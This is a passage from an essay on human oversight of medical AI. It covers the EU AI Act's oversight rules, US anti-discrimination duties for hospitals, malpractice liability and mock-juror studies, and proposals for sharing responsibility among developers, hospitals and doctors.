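The EU's AI Act treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

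The power to disregard an output is the freedom that premise 5 requires. But awareness of automation bias is a weak protection against it, since flawed advice misled even doctors trained in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable this awareness falls on the developer, although the bias also has personal and organisational causes in the hospital. They add that a breach would be hard to prove, because often nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. During drafting, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop cannot correct errors in every case, but the final preamble omits this warning.

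The Act is stricter about AI systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 14 doesn't require this for an AI system that reports or rules out cancer.

Makers of medical devices do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* explains that the later date covers most AI medical devices.

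Article 14 may never apply to these devices in its present form. The amendments allow the EU to limit the Act where medical device law already has similar requirements for AI. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate proposal to exempt AI medical devices from all the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later restore some of them.

Having a doctor in charge can also weaken a patient's right to an explanation. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026) observes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that this right may not apply when a doctor formally makes the decision. This could be true even if the doctor saw only a score and followed it.

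### A duty on hospitals to look for discrimination

A US rule makes the organisation that provides care responsible for looking for bias in its decision support tools. The rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through these tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, even a triage flowchart counts as a tool.

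In October 2025 a court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and HHS, the US health department, says it will continue to enforce them.

It makes sense to give hospitals this duty because they can compare thousands of patients. However, the search starts with a tool's inputs. The care programme algorithm used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to examine it but might not have looked for racial bias. If the algorithm had used only costs and diagnoses, the duty to search might not have covered it, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

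### What a doctor can actually check

The next table compares what these rules expect of a doctor with what she can do.

| What she is expected to know or check | Who expects it | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the information behind a recommendation is right for this patient | FDA | Often possible if she has time to talk to the patient and read the record |
| Whether the tool's training data suit her patients | FSMB, FDA | Possible only if the developer discloses enough |
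| Whether the tool is biased against a group | FSMB | Rarely possible without an audit of many patients |
| How a black-box tool reached its output | FSMB | She can only guess |
| Whether she trusts the tool too much | EU AI Act | She can know about the tendency without noticing it in herself |

Even the feasible checks take time. Ashoo divides checking an LLM's answer into three steps. The doctor first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the stated information. She then decides whether the model interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and any conflicting findings. Last, she judges whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits her patient. The first step is straightforward, but the third may require her to work out the answer herself, which removes much of the reason for using an LLM.

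In *Percentages and reasons* (2024), Herrmann, Andreas Wabro and Eva Winkler argue that time would not solve the problem. When a doctor disagrees with a black box that is more accurate on average, they see no rational way for her to resolve the disagreement. She usually knows whether a case is difficult for her, but she cannot tell whether it is difficult for the system, because AI systems sometimes fail on cases that look easy to people. They therefore propose reconsidering the demand that she bear ultimate responsibility.

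This conclusion is too strong for the chest-pain case, where the doctor discovered that the system was using the wrong time. Herrmann and colleagues accept that she has an especially strong reason to trust her own judgement when she has information the system lacks. Their argument is more convincing when a radiologist has the same image as the system and interprets it differently.

### Liability for following and for overruling

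To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means under US law for a doctor who uses AI. The table gives the likely result if the patient is harmed.

| AI recommends | Doctor's response | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows | None, even if the AI was wrong for this patient |
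| Standard care | Overrules it and gives unusual care | Liable |
| Unusual care | Follows | Liable |
| Unusual care | Overrules it and gives standard care | None, even if the AI was right |

Doctors are therefore safest giving standard care whatever the AI recommends. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from following AI advice that is better than standard care. The incentives could change as AI becomes part of standard care. Cestonaro and colleagues cite the view that a radiologist might then face liability for departing from the AI's reading.

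Jurors may not follow the legal analysis exactly. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge doctors in such cases. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors seemed more reasonable if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. But when it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice did not seem more reasonable than those who accepted it.

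### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

In NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues reported a study of simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim 2026, Axios). When the AI had also missed it, the figures were about 50% and 64%.

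The radiologist made the same mistake either way, so an AI system seems to protect a doctor from blame when it shares her error and make blame more likely when it disagrees with her. The flag may justify blaming her more, since it gave her a chance to look again, but how much more depends on how often such flags are false. When jurors learned the AI's error rate, the share who sided with the patient fell to about 49% in the bleed case. It fell only to about 73% in the cancer case, a drop that could be due to chance.

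Error rates matter because courts see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 AI flags and is right about 95. The 95 patients she spared further tests have no reason to sue, so a jury can hear only the other five cases, and in all of them the AI was right.

Bernstein worries that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans and tests to protect themselves. The earlier formula for deciding when to treat, $h/(h+m)$, also works for further tests. If a missed disease is 19 times as harmful as a needless test, the threshold is again a 5% probability of disease. If fear of a lawsuit makes a doctor give a missed disease twice as much weight, her threshold becomes

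$$\frac{1}{1+38} \approx 2.6\%$$

She would then test patients whose risk is between 2.6% and 5%, although on average the test does them more harm than good. She would also dismiss fewer of the AI's alarms, whether correct or false.

The way a doctor works also affects how jurors judge her. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis in a case involving AI. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to ask for two readings. But the second reading would take up some of the time AI is supposed to save. It may also protect the radiologist more than the patient, because the AI can still mislead a doctor who has judged the case alone first.

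These experiments are an imperfect guide to real trials, in which lawyers challenge the evidence and jurors deliberate. As Bettelheim notes, courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. However, doctors may change their behaviour because of what they expect a jury to think, even if they never face one.

### Is the doctor taking the blame for other people's mistakes?

Suppose a developer trains a model on a poor proxy label and a hospital installs it without an audit. A doctor sees a low score that looks normal and sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The developer and the hospital had a better chance of finding the problem, but the doctor made the last decision and her name is in the record.

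Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, in a passage that Bettelheim quotes, that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI suppliers, health systems or regulators.

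It is unfair to blame a doctor for a fault that she could not have discovered. It also endangers later patients, because the developer and the hospital have less reason to correct the fault if the doctor is held liable for the harm.

The reply is that someone who knows the patient must take responsibility for the decision. Funer and Wiesing argue that doctors need freedom to depart from general rules, because those rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances and wishes. A doctor must not ignore a tool that would benefit the patient, but she has a right, and sometimes a duty, to reject its advice if she can argue that something else would be better for this patient. The patient also needs a particular person to question. If responsibility is spread among a developer, a hospital committee and several clinicians, each may assume that another has checked.

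The reply shows that the doctor should have to explain her decision, but not that she should be liable for every fault in the tool. Funer and Wiesing themselves base her freedom on what serves the patient, and accept limits on it where other means would serve the patient better. In the chest-pain case, the doctor could fairly be blamed if she had never asked when the heavy feeling began. But if the score had been wrong because the developer had mislabelled thousands of earlier patients, asking her patient more questions would not have revealed the error.

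### Ways to divide responsibility

Cestonaro and colleagues reviewed proposals for dividing liability. One, by Abràmoff and colleagues, would make developers liable for autonomous systems that hospitals use properly, but leave doctors fully liable when AI only assists them. A developer could easily exploit this distinction by adding a button for a doctor to approve each output. The autonomous system would then count as "assistive", even if the doctor had no time to check the outputs.

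Sung and Poon would look at who had enough control to prevent the accident. This test fits the evidence better, because a doctor's control depends on her information and time as well as her formal authority. It also supports Channa and colleagues' proposal, also in the review, that primary care doctors should not be liable for wrong results from AI in a speciality they lack the knowledge to judge.

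A patient may be unable to find out who caused an error, especially when a model is opaque. Chan therefore proposes treating doctors, manufacturers and hospitals as a common enterprise that is liable for harm without proof of fault. The patient could claim from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves, though a small practice might struggle to recover what a large company owed it. Mezrich suggests a fund like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries, and the World Health Organization has also asked governments to consider this approach. Patients would not have to prove who was at fault, but developers would have little reason to improve their tools unless the fund charged them more for tools that caused more harm.

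In the United States, the "learned intermediary" doctrine can prevent patients from suing manufacturers directly, because it treats the doctor as the informed person between product and patient. This assumes that the manufacturer has told the doctor what she needs to know. In Europe, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients harmed by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence.

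In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would help doctors under any system of liability. A complete shield would go too far, because it would also protect a doctor who approved a drug even though the patient had just told her about an allergy to it.

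The following division combines the principle of control with the duties that the FSMB and the FDA recommend.

| | Main duties | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Disclose the label, the training data, results for different groups and known failures | A bad label or a weakness it failed to disclose |
| Hospital | Test the tool on its own patients, audit it, set thresholds and give staff time to review outputs | An unsuitable threshold, or more outputs than staff can check |
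| Doctor | Compare the output with the patient, explain the decision and report suspected faults | Overlooking a clear sign that the output does not fit the patient |

Some errors will involve the doctor, the hospital and the developer. A doctor may miss a clear sign because the hospital gave her two minutes to review an output that the developer had described as highly reliable. To divide the blame fairly, a court or medical board would need to know what the system showed her, what other information she had and how long she had to decide. The FSMB wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit, but hospitals would also have to record the conditions in which doctors used them.
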